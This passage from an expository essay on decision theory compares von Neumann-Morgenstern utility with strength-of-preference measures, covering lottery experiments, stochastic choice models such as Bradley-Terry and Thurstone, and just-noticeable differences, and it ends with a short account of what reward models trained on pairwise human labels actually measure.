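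The diminishing value of money and a person's attitude to risk can cancel out in u. Suppose someone always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, so u(x) = x, but the value of money to her grows only with its square root, so v(x) = √x. Then u = v². Her Arrow–Pratt measure is zero, and most economists would call her risk-neutral. But she seeks risk relative to what the money is worth to her, because she accepts some gambles that lower her expected v.

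One argument suggests that f should have a simple shape. Following John Pratt, analysts often assume that adding the same sum to every prize of a gamble adds that sum to its certainty equivalent. In Bouyssou and Vansnick's example, someone who would exchange an even chance of 1,000 or nothing for 350 would also exchange an even chance of 1,050 or 50 for 400. This seems reasonable for small additions but not for large ones, since a rich person may care less about the same gamble. Bouyssou and Vansnick find the assumption more convincing when the amount added to every prize is equal in value, not in money. They prove that, for smooth functions of money, f must then be either a straight line or an exponential curve, bent either way. Maurice Allais, a French economist and critic of expected utility, had claimed in 1979 that the same assumption forces u and v to coincide. Ben's curve is a counterexample,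 because on it an even chance of values 0 and 1 is as good as 0.3 for certain, and an even chance of values 1 and 2 is as good as 1.3, as the assumption requires.

### Axioms that would close the gap

One can infer strength of preference from choices between lotteries by adding an axiom that connects the two. Bouyssou and Vansnick identified exactly which axiom is needed. Assume that a person has both a vNM utility u and a value function v, and that for every lottery there is some sure outcome she finds just as good. Then u and v coincide, apart from their unit and zero point, if and only if, whenever she finds y for certain as good as an even chance of x or z, she prefers y to x by as much as she prefers z to y.

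The proof works by repeated halving. The condition puts the outcome with utility 0.5 at the midpoint in value, the outcomes with utilities 0.25 and 0.75 at the quarter points, and so on, until only a straight line can relate utility to value. Anna meets the condition, but Ben doesn't, because for him b is as good as an even chance of a or c but much closer to a in value.

With only a few outcomes, there may be no sure outcome as good as a given gamble, so the axiom has to be broader. It must require that a person's choice between any two even-chance gambles agree with her comparison of the corresponding preference differences. Even then, as with the three scored answers, agreement about which difference is larger may not determine the ratios between differences.

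In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* (1982), Sarin assumes that people can compare preference differences between acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, as well as between outcomes. If, in every state, someone prefers act a to act b by as much as she prefers a′ to b′, she must also do so overall. His key assumption is that the preference difference between two acts, given one state, does not depend on the consequences they share in other states.

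Let (x, y) be the gamble that gives x if a coin lands heads and y if it lands tails. Suppose a person thinks the coin is fair, so (x, y) is as good as (y, x) for her, and suppose she prefers y to x by as much as she prefers z to y.

1. Because the coin is fair, going from (x, x) to (y, x) is as big an improvement as going from (x, x) to (x, y).
2. Going from (x, y) to (y, y) is as big an improvement as going from (x, x) to (y, x), because both replace x by y on heads and change nothing on tails.
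3. Going from (x, y) to (x, z) is as big an improvement as going from (x, x) to (x, y), because both raise tails by an equal step and change nothing on heads.
4. So (y, y) and (x, z) improve on (x, y) by the same amount, and she must find them equally good.

In other words, getting y for certain is as good as an even chance of x or z. Equal differences in value therefore correspond to equal differences in vNM utility.

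Independence alone does not require Ben to satisfy Sarin's assumption. Suppose there is a fourth job, m, to which he gives a value of 0.5. On his curve its utility is 0.71. Suppose also that he values each gamble as much as the sure outcome he finds equally good, and that the outcome on tails improves from a to m. If heads gives him a, the gamble's value rises from 0 to about 0.20. If heads gives him c, it rises from 0.30 to about 0.70. The same improvement on tails is therefore worth about twice as much to him when heads gives him c, which violates Sarin's assumption. It does not violate independence, because he still finds m better than a on tails whatever heads gives him. Independence concerns only which gamble is better, and Sarin's assumption extends it to how much better.

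The usual defence of independence is that heads and tails never happen together, so the outcome on one cannot affect what the outcome on the other is worth. That defence seems to support Sarin's assumption too. Ben can reply that he is judging whole gambles, and that an improvement on tails does more for him when tails is the only outcome that would leave him without a good result. I see no inconsistency in that reply, but it gives up part of the most natural reason for accepting independence.

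### The case for a single utility

Bouyssou and Vansnick lean towards treating the bridging condition as a standard of rationality. They ask how someone who accepts the axioms of expected utility and can compare preference differences might justify a gap between her u and her v. She could say that she misjudges probabilities, enjoys or dislikes bearing risk, or fears regret or disappointment. But the existing models of these influences all conflict with a strict reading of expected utility. Bouyssou and Vansnick knew of no clear account of an influence that was specific to risk but compatible with the axioms. They concluded that the bridging condition demands hardly more of a rational person than expected utility already does.

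One candidate is a dislike of spread in value, which was central to a dispute at a colloquium in Paris in 1952. Allais argued there that a theory of risk must account for how people value outcomes, how they distort probabilities, the average value of a gamble and the dispersion around that average. If vNM utility measured value, he said, expected utility would leave dispersion out. Leonard Savage, who defended expected utility, denied that any usable value function existed apart from choices under risk. Luce and Raiffa, among others, held instead that u and v are different functions, so u can already allow for dispersion. Ben's curve does this by penalizing gambles with widely spread values. Allais maintained that a vNM utility function, if a person had one, would have to coincide with her value function, and he offered several proofs. Bouyssou and Vansnick reject his 1985 theorem because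 its conclusion does not follow without their bridging condition.

The economist John Harsanyi also read vNM utility as a measure of how strongly people prefer things, but he accepted expected utility. His 1955 theorem concerns a planner who chooses for a group. If the planner and all the members satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the planner is indifferent whenever every member is, then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the members' vNM utilities. Harsanyi saw this as a foundation for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize total welfare.

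Suppose Ben has a twin with the same preferences. The planner can give b to both, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets c and which gets a. Each twin is indifferent, since he faces either b or an even chance of a or c. The planner must be indifferent too, and the vNM utilities add up to 1 either way. But the values add up to 0.6 if both get b and to 1 if one gets a and the other c, so a planner who wanted to maximize total value would toss the coin.

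Amartya Sen objected that the theorem is about adding up vNM utilities, and amounts to utilitarianism only if those utilities measure welfare. John Weymark later developed the point using measurement theory. Expected utility is only one way to represent a ranking of lotteries, and any increasing transformation of it represents the same ranking. For example, one can rank Ben's lotteries by the value v of the sure outcome he would exchange each one for, which is f⁻¹ of the average of f(v). This gives the same ranking but treats v, not u, as the measure of each outcome, so his choices do not favour either description.

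Harsanyi argued that the risks a person will accept to get something show how important it is to her. He added that the axioms exclude any liking or dislike of gambling itself, so nothing else could explain her choices. The axioms plausibly do exclude this, but it doesn't follow that only importance remains, because Ben is cautious without having any feelings about gambling. If "importance" just means vNM utility, Harsanyi's claim is true by definition, and the planner still lacks a reason to add up those numbers. If it means something Ben could report without thinking about lotteries, the claim amounts to the bridging condition and needs its own support.

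Jonathan Baron, a psychologist, defends a single utility on different grounds. He regards utility as the extent to which an outcome achieves a person's goals. Gambles, ratings and comparisons of differences are all imperfect ways to measure that one quantity, so if they disagree, at least one of them is in error. On this view, if Ben's answers give 0.5 by one method and 0.3 by another, we should look for the source of the error rather than conclude that he has two scales. Unlike Harsanyi's argument, this one predicts that the methods should agree more closely once we correct for the known errors.

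Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi showed in 1996 that one can also interpret expected utility without referring to strength of preference or to caution. If we scale u to run from 0 to 1, we can treat u(x) as the probability that x is at least as good as an uncertain target that does not depend on the lottery. The expected utility of a lottery is then the probability that its outcome reaches the target. The person from the standard gamble, whose utilities are 0 for $500, 0.6 for $600 and 1 for $1,000, chooses as if she were trying to reach a target that lies between $500 and $600 with probability 0.6 and between $600 and $1,000 with probability 0.4. A utility difference is the probability that the target falls between two outcomes. People need not have such targets, but the interpretation weakens the assumption that utility differences must measure an inner quantity, because the same arithmetic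 fits a probability.

### Experiments that compare the two functions

To find out whether u and v coincide, an experimenter has to measure v without using risk. Bouyssou and Vansnick review the methods. Some researchers ask people to rate outcomes directly, or to name an outcome midway between two others in psychological value. Others ask what a person would exchange for each improvement. All these methods rely on introspection, and some people don't accept the questions. In 1952, Allais asked respondents whether their preference for inheriting 400 million rather than 200 million would be stronger than their preference for inheriting 300 million rather than 100 million. The economist Mark Machina later wrote that he would answer by asking what the question meant.

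L. Robin Keller measured both functions in 29 cases. They coincided in only three, ten showed relative risk aversion, and the other sixteen fit neither description. The same person could also have different relative risk attitudes towards different attributes of the outcomes. So Ben's pattern exists but is not the general rule, and a single curve f may not fit everything one person cares about.

*The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* reports a much larger field study of 253 farmers' decisions about price risk, with measurements in two consecutive years. An exponential relation between u and v fit the data clearly better than a straight line, as the argument about adding equal amounts of value predicts. Most of the farmers were risk-seeking relative to their own values, the opposite of Ben. Their relative risk attitudes showed no statistically significant change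 between the two years, but the correlation between the two years' measurements was low. If relative risk attitude is a lasting trait, these measurements captured it poorly.

A gap between u and v may come from the questions used to measure them and not from two distinct quantities. In 1983 Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville found that u and v differed about as much as two versions of u measured with different lottery questions, even though two measurements of the same function should agree. Bouyssou and Vansnick add that people may partly construct their preferences while they answer. They also ask whether v, which is harder to measure than u, might depend on the method of questioning as u does, but they knew of no study that had tested this. However, when experimenters asked participants why their two functions differed, the participants pointed to features specific to risk.

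### Removing the effect of distorted probabilities

One known source of error is the way people treat probabilities. According to prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people weight an outcome of probability p by w(p), which can differ from p. On average, they overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones, as the early betting studies found. They give a chance of one third about the right weight, but a chance of two thirds a weight of only about 0.51.

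As in the standard gamble for $600, an experimenter who ignores probability weighting will mistake it for curvature in the utility function. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount, but gives a two-thirds chance a weight of 0.51, would find about 16,100 francs for certain as good as a gamble that pays 26,810 francs with probability two thirds and 5,000 francs otherwise. An experimenter who assumes expected utility would place the 16,100 francs two thirds of the way up that person's utility scale, when it is about halfway up.

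Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a way round the problem, the tradeoff method. Rather than correct the probability, it makes the weight cancel out. The following questions come from a later experiment:

1. Gamble A gives a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and 2,000 francs otherwise. Gamble B gives a one-third chance of a larger prize and only 1,000 francs otherwise. Find the prize t₁ that makes the person indifferent.
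2. Replace the 5,000 francs in gamble A by t₁, and find the new prize t₂ in gamble B that makes her indifferent again.
3. Continue in the same way to get t₃, t₄ and so on.

Let w be the weight that she gives to the one-third chance. The answer to the first question means that

w·u(t₁) + (1 − w)·u(1,000) = w·u(5,000) + (1 − w)·u(2,000),

which rearranges to

w·(u(t₁) − u(5,000)) = (1 − w)·(u(2,000) − u(1,000)).

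The answer to the second question gives an equation with the same right-hand side and w·(u(t₂) − u(t₁)) on the left. So u(t₂) − u(t₁) = u(t₁) − u(5,000), whatever w is. The amounts form a standard sequence, with equal steps in utility. The weight only has to be positive and stay the same throughout, which requires the prizes to keep the same order from best to worst. The experimenter doesn't need to know the probability. She can make the prizes depend on an election or an illness, or tell the person that the better outcome will "probably" happen.

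Wakker and Deneffe tried this with imaginary medical decisions. Fifty-four students and medical residents chose between two operations without knowing which of two diseases they had, and the researchers kept 41 sets of answers. Starting from 6 years of life, the average steps led to 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The tradeoff method therefore put 17.0 years halfway up the utility scale between 6 and 31.5 years, while certainty-equivalent questions put 15.2 years there. Probability-equivalent questions, which 20 of the participants answered, gave 17 years a utility of about 0.70 instead of 0.5.

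A second experiment, about investments, gave a similar curve for money under the tradeoff method. An analyst using the standard questions would have concluded that utility curves more for years of life than for money. According to the tradeoff method, it curves about equally for both, and the extra caution about life comes from departures from expected utility. But errors accumulate in this method because each answer is used in the next question. Also, 16 participants across the two experiments kept all their steps equal, which may have been a shortcut.

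These experiments did not measure v separately. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) did, in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*. They asked 47 economics students in France the francs questions above, then had them judge strength of preference directly. Each student compared a change from 5,000 francs to her own t₁ with a second change that started from t₁, and said which mattered more to her. The experimenters adjusted the second change until the two seemed equal to her, then repeated the step from the new amount. This produced a second sequence of amounts without using gambles.

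| Utility step | Tradeoff questions (francs) | Strength judgements (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences between the two sequences was statistically significant. For 34 of the students, the researchers also measured utility with certainty equivalents. Gambles with a one-third chance of the better prize gave much the same curve as before. Gambles with a two-thirds chance gave a clearly more bent curve when the researchers assumed expected utility, but the discrepancy disappeared once they replaced the probability of two thirds with the weight of 0.51. After this correction, all four methods agreed within the limits of the data, as we would expect if Baron is right.

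The agreement is not conclusive. The two sequences share their first step by design, since the strength questions begin with the t₁ from the tradeoff questions. After that, the average amounts in the strength judgements are always higher, by 12 per cent at the end. Abdellaoui and colleagues attribute this to the first two amounts acting as anchors. With 47 people and widely scattered answers, the test could easily miss a modest real difference, although it did detect the large distortion at two thirds. The stakes were imaginary, and the researchers applied the same weights to everyone. For another type of lottery question, the correction increased the disagreement, and they suspect this was due to a bias in how people adjust probabilities.

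We can also expect the tradeoff and strength answers to agree for a reason that has little to do with v. In every tradeoff question, the person weighs a higher prize against the same loss of 1,000 francs in the other event. She may well answer by judging how much the higher prize matters to her, which the strength questions ask directly. The certainty-equivalent results make it less likely that one shortcut produced all the answers, but they don't rule out that people judged sums of money in the same way throughout.

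The correction probably accounts for part of the gap in earlier experiments, where researchers had assumed expected utility. But it explains the farmers' results poorly, because underweighting large chances makes people look more averse to risk than they are, and most of the farmers looked risk seeking. Distorted probabilities could make them look that way only if the lotteries offered small chances of the better price.

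The function that matched the strength judgements is also not a vNM utility. Someone who gives a two-thirds chance a weight of 0.51 violates independence, and no function on the outcomes has an expected value that ranks lotteries as she does. The experiment therefore supports a match between v and the utility function of prospect theory, where the probability weights account for part of a person's attitude to risk. Ben treats probabilities correctly and satisfies every axiom of expected utility, so his utilities need no correction. The tradeoff method, which uses only choices between gambles, would again give him a utility of 0.5 for b. The results suggest that Ben is not typical of economics students choosing between sums of money, but they cannot show that a person like him is irrational or that his 0.3 is a mistake.

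## Deriving utility differences from how often one option is chosen

Anna and Ben give the same answer to the same question every time, but real people waver. Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered one of their subjects a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a prize and a one-third chance of losing 5¢. He refused it all 14 times when the prize was 7¢ and took it all 14 times when the prize was 16¢. For prizes in between, he sometimes took and sometimes refused the same gamble, and he tended to take it more often as the prize grew.

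Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, listed several ways to deal with such behaviour. One can call the inconsistent choices mistakes, or deny that the options were really the same, since a dollar now differs from a dollar in ten minutes. One can also read every reversal as a sign of indifference, but then people would turn out to be indifferent between almost everything. Davidson and Marschak treated the frequencies as data instead. They looked for a utility function such that

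P(w, x) ≥ P(y, z) if and only if u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z),

where P(w, x) is the probability that a person who must choose between w and x chooses w. If someone takes hot chocolate over coffee on 90 mornings in 100, and tea over herbal tea on 70, her utility difference is larger for the first pair. She doesn't have to gamble or compare any differences herself.

The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Gustav Fechner and his successors built scales of sensation from how often people noticed a difference between, for example, two weights. According to an old adage in that field, differences that people notice equally often are equal, "unless noticed always or never". Utility needs the same proviso, because people always take 6¢ over 5¢ and always take thousands of dollars over nothing. Without it, the two utility differences would count as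 equal, which Davidson and Marschak called "intuitively absurd". They therefore restricted their theory to pairs of options from which the person does not always choose the same one.

### What the different models assume

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that the felt value of an option varies between occasions, following a normal distribution, and that people choose whichever option feels better at the time. In the simplest version, the variation is equally large for all options, so the probability of choosing w over x depends only on the difference between their average values.

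Bradley and Terry, in 1952, gave each item a positive number π and set the probability of choosing w over x at π(w)/(π(w) + π(x)). If u is the logarithm of π, this is the logistic function of u(w) − u(x). Luce derived the same rule in 1959 from an axiom about larger menus, which requires the ratio between the chances of two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If someone is twice as likely to choose tea as coffee when those are the only drinks, she must still be twice as likely when there is also hot chocolate. For choices between pairs, a simpler condition does the same work, the product rule:

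P(w, x) · P(x, y) · P(y, w) = P(x, w) · P(y, x) · P(w, y).

*A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* points out that most experiments and surveys can't collect data on all the menus these two results require.

Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and Luce each assume a particular curve from utility differences to choice probabilities. Davidson and Marschak asked when there is any utility function whose differences have the same order as the choice probabilities. One requirement, the quadruple condition, follows from simple algebra. If u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z), adding u(x) − u(y) to both sides gives u(w) − u(y) ≥ u(x) − u(z). So whenever P(w, x) ≥ P(y, z), P(w, y) ≥ P(x, z) must also hold.

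The other requirement is a rich enough set of options. For any two options there must be a third midway between them, meaning that the person chooses the first over the third as often as she chooses the third over the second. Two further conditions allow the experimenter to copy a step elsewhere on the scale and to divide a large step into many small equal ones. Davidson and Marschak proved that, when the set of options is this rich, a suitable utility function exists if and only if the quadruple condition holds. The economist Gérard Debreu had already reached a similar result in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, using a different definition of richness. In both cases the function is unique up to positive affine transformation, so it is relatively cardinal, and nobody has to assume a curve.

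With only a few options, the ratios between differences do depend on the curve. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is the logarithm of the odds:

u(w) − u(x) = ln(P(w, x) / (1 − P(w, x))).

If someone chooses w over x 90 per cent of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the utility difference is ln 9, or about 2.20. The table compares this conversion with Thurstone's.

| How often w beats x | Gap with the logistic curve | Gap with the normal curve |
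|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 |

The units are arbitrary, so only ratios within a column matter. The gap for 99.9 per cent is 6.3 times the gap for 75 per cent on the logistic curve, but 4.6 times on the normal curve. Finding out which curve is right takes a lot of data. Suppose w beats x 75 per cent of the time, and x beats y equally often. Then w should beat y 90.0 per cent of the time on the logistic curve and 91.1 per cent on the normal curve. Even an experimenter who knew the first two frequencies exactly would need nearly 3,000 choices between w and y to separate the two predictions by two standard errors.

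The choice of curve can also affect conclusions about people's attitudes to risk. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, imagine shoppers who compare three offers: a sure $25, an even chance of $40, and a 10 per cent chance of $100. One shopper is risk seeking and another is risk averse, yet their utility differences come in the same order. Both will choose the sure $25 over the 10 per cent chance most reliably, and over the even chance least reliably, so the order of the frequencies can't show which shopper is risk seeking. A researcher who assumes the normal curve could still get a precise estimate of a shopper's attitude to risk, but the margin of error would account for chance variation in the sample and not for the possibility that the curve is wrong.

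### A gap is strength divided by noise

Suppose a person has a value function v, and each time she compares w with x she perceives the true difference v(w) − v(x) plus a random error. She chooses w if the total is positive. Let s measure the typical size of the error. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, then

P(w, x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(w) − v(x))/s)).

Taking the logarithm of the odds gives

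ln(P(w, x) / (1 − P(w, x))) = (v(w) − v(x)) / s.

The left-hand side is the utility difference that a Bradley–Terry model assigns to the pair, and the right-hand side is the strength of her preference divided by the noise in her choices.

If the strength is 2.2 and the noise is 1, she chooses w 90 per cent of the time and the gap is 2.2. If the noise doubles, perhaps because she is tired, the gap falls to 1.1 and she chooses w only 75 per cent of the time, although she prefers w as strongly as before. An observer who sees only the 75 per cent can't tell whether her preference is half as strong or her choices are twice as noisy.

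Dividing the strength of a preference by the noise only changes the unit if the noise is the same for every pair. If the noise varies between pairs, even the order of the gaps can be wrong. A preference of strength 3 with noise of 3 gives a gap of 1 and a frequency of 73 per cent, while a weaker preference of strength 1 with noise of one half gives a gap of 2 and a frequency of 88 per cent.

### Savage's pony and two bicycles

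Savage put a case of this kind to Luce in private correspondence. A boy can have a pony, an ordinary bicycle or a sophisticated bicycle. He wavers between the pony and either bicycle, slightly favouring the pony over the ordinary bicycle and the sophisticated bicycle over the pony. He chooses the sophisticated bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation.

Suppose that "slightly favouring" an option means choosing it 55 per cent of the time. The odds are then 11 to 9, and the utility gap is 0.20. The sophisticated bicycle is 0.20 above the pony and the pony is 0.20 above the ordinary bicycle, so the two bicycles must be 0.40 apart. With that gap, the boy should choose the sophisticated bicycle over the ordinary one about 60 per cent of the time. Repeating the calculation with the normal curve instead of the logistic one also gives about 60 per cent. If he actually chooses the sophisticated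 bicycle 99 times in 100, the logistic gap should be 4.60, more than eleven times as large.

So the example refutes the Bradley–Terry model and the simplest version of Thurstone's for this boy. It doesn't refute Davidson and Marschak's more general definition, because a sufficiently odd curve could assign 55 per cent to one step and 99 per cent to two. A small change to the example rules out such a curve. Suppose that adding a bell to the ordinary bicycle is just enough to make the boy choose it over the pony exactly half the time. He still chooses the sophisticated bicycle over the one with the bell 99 times in 100. On any curve, the pony and the bicycle with the bell have the same utility. He should therefore choose the sophisticated bicycle over the pony 99 times in 100 as well, but he still wavers between those two.

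The boy may still have preference differences, and they may still add up. He may find it hard to compare a pony with a bicycle because they are good in different ways, and easy to compare two bicycles when one is better in every respect. For example, the ordinary bicycle could have a value of 0 to him, the pony 1 and the sophisticated bicycle 2. If the noise is 5 in comparisons that involve the pony and 0.44 in the comparison between the bicycles, he chooses as Savage described. He is then nearly certain to choose the sophisticated bicycle over the ordinary one mostly because the noise is low, and he may not prefer it by very much.

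*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies a model that allows for this, in which the probability of a choice depends on how different the options are as well as on their utilities. In such a model, how often an option is chosen doesn't measure strength of preference unless one has separate information about the noise. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter's framework allows another response, because it also covers theories in which strength of preference is not a difference between two utilities. One could then say that the boy has a very strong preference between the bicycles and weak preferences involving the pony, but the differences on a single utility scale would not measure those strengths.

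Luce and Suppes discussed the example in their 1965 survey of the field, where they distinguished two forms of strength of preference. According to Baccelli and Mongin, Luce and Suppes in the end acknowledged that they could not fully accommodate the example.

### Choosers without a stable ordering

Baccelli and Mongin reject the inference from choice frequencies to preference differences. Luce and Raiffa's objection to lottery-based differences applies here too, since no axiom mentions preference differences. Baccelli and Mongin also have an objection specific to frequencies. Theorists developed models of random choice for people who have no stable preference ordering, or who make errors when acting on one. Baccelli and Mongin find it very strange to credit such people with an orderly ranking of preference differences, which requires more than a ranking of the options.

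Baccelli and Mongin distinguish two views of where the randomness in choices comes from. Luce and Suppes located it in the act of choosing, and Suppes tried to derive the choice probabilities from a learning process in which rewards gradually strengthen some responses. On the other view, the preferences themselves vary, and the person acts on whichever ordering she has at the moment. Baccelli and Mongin think the objection holds on both views.

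It seems weaker against someone who has stable preferences and makes errors. Such a person can prefer some things strongly and others weakly, and make more errors when little is at stake. But the gaps reflect the strength of her preferences only if her errors depend on it. If she presses the wrong button 5 per cent of the time in every pair, she will choose the better option 95 per cent of the time, and every gap will be 2.94 whatever her preferences are.

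The objection is stronger when preferences vary. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit of value on nine mornings out of ten, and prefers coffee by 20 units on the tenth. She chooses tea 90 per cent of the time, so the derived utility of tea is 2.20 higher than that of coffee. Yet her preferences favour coffee by an average of 1.1 units, since (9 × 1 − 20)/10 = −1.1. The frequency depends on how many mornings she prefers tea, but not on how strong her preference is each morning. The same arithmetic applies to a group in which nine people mildly prefer tea and the tenth strongly prefers coffee.

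### Just-noticeable differences as a unit of strength

Some economists have drawn the opposite conclusion and treated the smallest difference a person can detect as a natural unit of preference strength. Francis Edgeworth proposed this in 1881 as a way to put utilitarianism into practice. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) defend a modern version in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*.

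A just-noticeable difference is the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person detects with a fixed probability, usually 75 per cent. Luce applied the idea to preference, using the example of sugar in coffee. Nobody can taste the difference that a single grain makes, so a person would be indifferent between n and n + 1 grains for every n. If indifference were transitive, she would not care how much sugar was in her coffee. Luce therefore allowed indifference to be intransitive. In his model, a person strictly prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) exceeds a threshold δ.

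The threshold serves as a unit for measuring utility differences. Suppose x is between four and five thresholds above y, and y is between one and two thresholds above z. Every utility function that represents the same preferences with the same threshold gives these same counts. Argenziano and Gilboa conclude that one can meaningfully call the step from y up to x larger than the step from z up to y. The scale is only almost unique, because the choices don't determine its shape within a single threshold. But it comes from ordinary choices without gambles, and the ordinalists thought such choices could reveal only a ranking.

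A chain of small steps also helps when people always choose the same option. Someone who would never choose unsweetened coffee over a cup with two spoonfuls of sugar may still waver between cups that differ by an eighth of a spoonful. The experimenter can count the steps between the extremes, whereas a direct choice between them would show only that the gap is large.

In the logistic model, a frequency of 75 per cent corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or 1.10. A just-noticeable difference is therefore a preference 1.10 times as strong as the noise, and counting such differences measures strength in units of noise. Argenziano and Gilboa extend this to comparisons between people. A disabled person may notice every extra 100 metres between a parking space and a door, when someone else would notice nothing. Likewise, an extra $100 produces fewer noticeable differences for a rich person than for a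 poor one. They prove that if society follows each person's preferences whenever only that person's share changes, it maximizes a weighted sum of utilities in which people who notice smaller differences get more weight.

The parking example is persuasive because the person who notices more also suffers more, but that isn't always the case. A trained taster might detect twenty steps of quality between two wines and a novice only two, though the novice would be just as sorry to get the worse one. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that counting noticeable differences can give counterintuitive results. Money is another difficulty if people see the amounts written down, since rich and poor alike will always take $101 over $100.

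There is still good reason to treat ease of discrimination as evidence of how strong a preference is, because someone who can't taste any difference between two cups can't prefer one for its taste. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter start from the premise, which they find intuitive, that people are more likely to choose what they prefer more strongly. Ease of choice, whether measured by frequencies or response times, is probably a good guide to strength when cups differ only in sugar, but with a pony and a bicycle it also depends on how hard the options are to compare.

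### Checks on triples and quadruples of options

Anyone who has choice frequencies can test whether a common scale fits them. The simplest tests use three options. Suppose w beats x 70 per cent of the time and x beats y 80 per cent of the time. The possible conditions on how often w beats y are, from weakest to strongest:

| Condition | How often w must beat y | What follows if the condition fails |
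|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | At least 50% | The frequencies don't even give a consistent ranking |
| Moderate transitivity | More than 70% | No utility scale fits, even if noise depends on how different the options are |
| Strong transitivity | At least 80% | No utility scale fits with one curve for all pairs |
| Product rule | 90.3% | The Bradley–Terry model is wrong |

The figure in the last row comes from multiplying the odds, 7/3 × 4 = 28/3. He and Natenzon proved that moderate transitivity is exactly what their model requires, so it is the condition to test if some pairs may be harder to compare than others. Davidson and Marschak showed that, for three options taken alone, strong transitivity guarantees a utility function of their general kind.

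With four options, every triple can pass and the scale still fail. Suppose the frequencies are as follows:

- w beats x 70%, w beats y 75%, w beats z 90%;
- x beats y 60%, x beats z 85%;
- y beats z 60%.

All four triples satisfy strong transitivity, but the quadruple condition fails. Since w beats x more often than y beats z, the step from x up to w should be larger than the step from z up to y. If we add the step from y up to x to both, w should beat y at least as often as x beats z. But w beats y 75 per cent of the time, and x beats z 85 per cent of the time.

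For a larger finite set, passing the quadruple condition isn't quite enough. The full test is to rank all the frequencies from highest to lowest, write down the inequalities they imply between utility differences, and check whether any set of utilities satisfies them all. Ten options give 45 pairs, which a computer can handle easily.

Sampling error can produce apparent violations. An option with a true frequency of 75 per cent will often be chosen between 66 and 84 per cent of the time in 25 trials. Adding more trials does not always help, because people remember their earlier answers. In a pilot study, Davidson and Marschak found that subjects almost always repeated their first choice when shown the same pair of gambles again. In the main experiment, they gave each of 17 students 319 choices and never offered anyone the same pair twice.

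With only one choice per pair, a practitioner can count cycles, in which w is chosen over x, x over y, and y over w. If strong transitivity holds and the choices are independent, no triple has more than a 25 per cent chance of producing a cycle, so a clearly higher rate over many triples is evidence against a common scale. A lower rate does little to support one, because people choosing by coin toss would also produce cycles a quarter of the time.

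Davidson and Marschak's theory also implies a test that links choice frequencies to choices between gambles. If both measure the same utility differences, then P(w, x) ≥ P(y, z) exactly when the person chooses an even chance of w or z over an even chance of x or y at least half the time. Suppose Ben's choices between jobs followed his value function with occasional errors, and the noise was the same for every pair. He would choose c over b more often than b over a, because he values the improvement from b to c more. To pass the test, he would have to prefer an even chance of a or c to b for certain, but he is indifferent. Anna would pass. If Ben's errors followed his vNM utility instead, he would pass too, and his choice frequencies would reflect the same caution as his choices between gambles.

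## What a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons recovers

The checks on triples and quadruples need choice frequencies, which the developer of a reward model seldom has because annotators usually see each pair of responses only once. The size of a reward gap therefore depends on how the developer fits the model as well as on what the annotators chose.

### From labels to scores

Annotators compare two responses to a prompt and label one as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the reward model that developers usually train on these labels as a language model with a small extra layer. The layer turns the model's internal representation of a prompt x and a response y into a single number, the score r(x, y).

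Let g be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator's choice had a probability of σ(g), where σ is the logistic function, and the loss for that label is

−ln σ(g) = ln(1 + exp(−g)).

Training changes the network's weights in small steps that reduce the average loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap g is −(1 − σ(g)), so the push towards a wider gap equals the probability the network gave to the opposite choice.

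| Gap before the step | Probability given to the annotator's choice | Loss | Push towards a wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Labels that contradict the current scores change them much more than labels that agree with them. According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

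The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Scores of 0, 1 and 4 for three answers have the same loss as scores of 100, 101 and 104, and adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change it either. So the labels are no evidence that a response scoring 4 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) calls such scores "unbounded and difficult to interpret", and notes that it is hard to find a threshold above which a response counts as good.

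Doubling the scores, however, changes the loss because it changes the predicted choice frequencies. Assuming the logistic curve therefore fixes the unit of the scale, which the expected-utility format leaves open. But this unit measures how predictable choices are, since the gap between two scores is at best the strength of the preference divided by the noise in people's choices.

### Where developers still use comparisons

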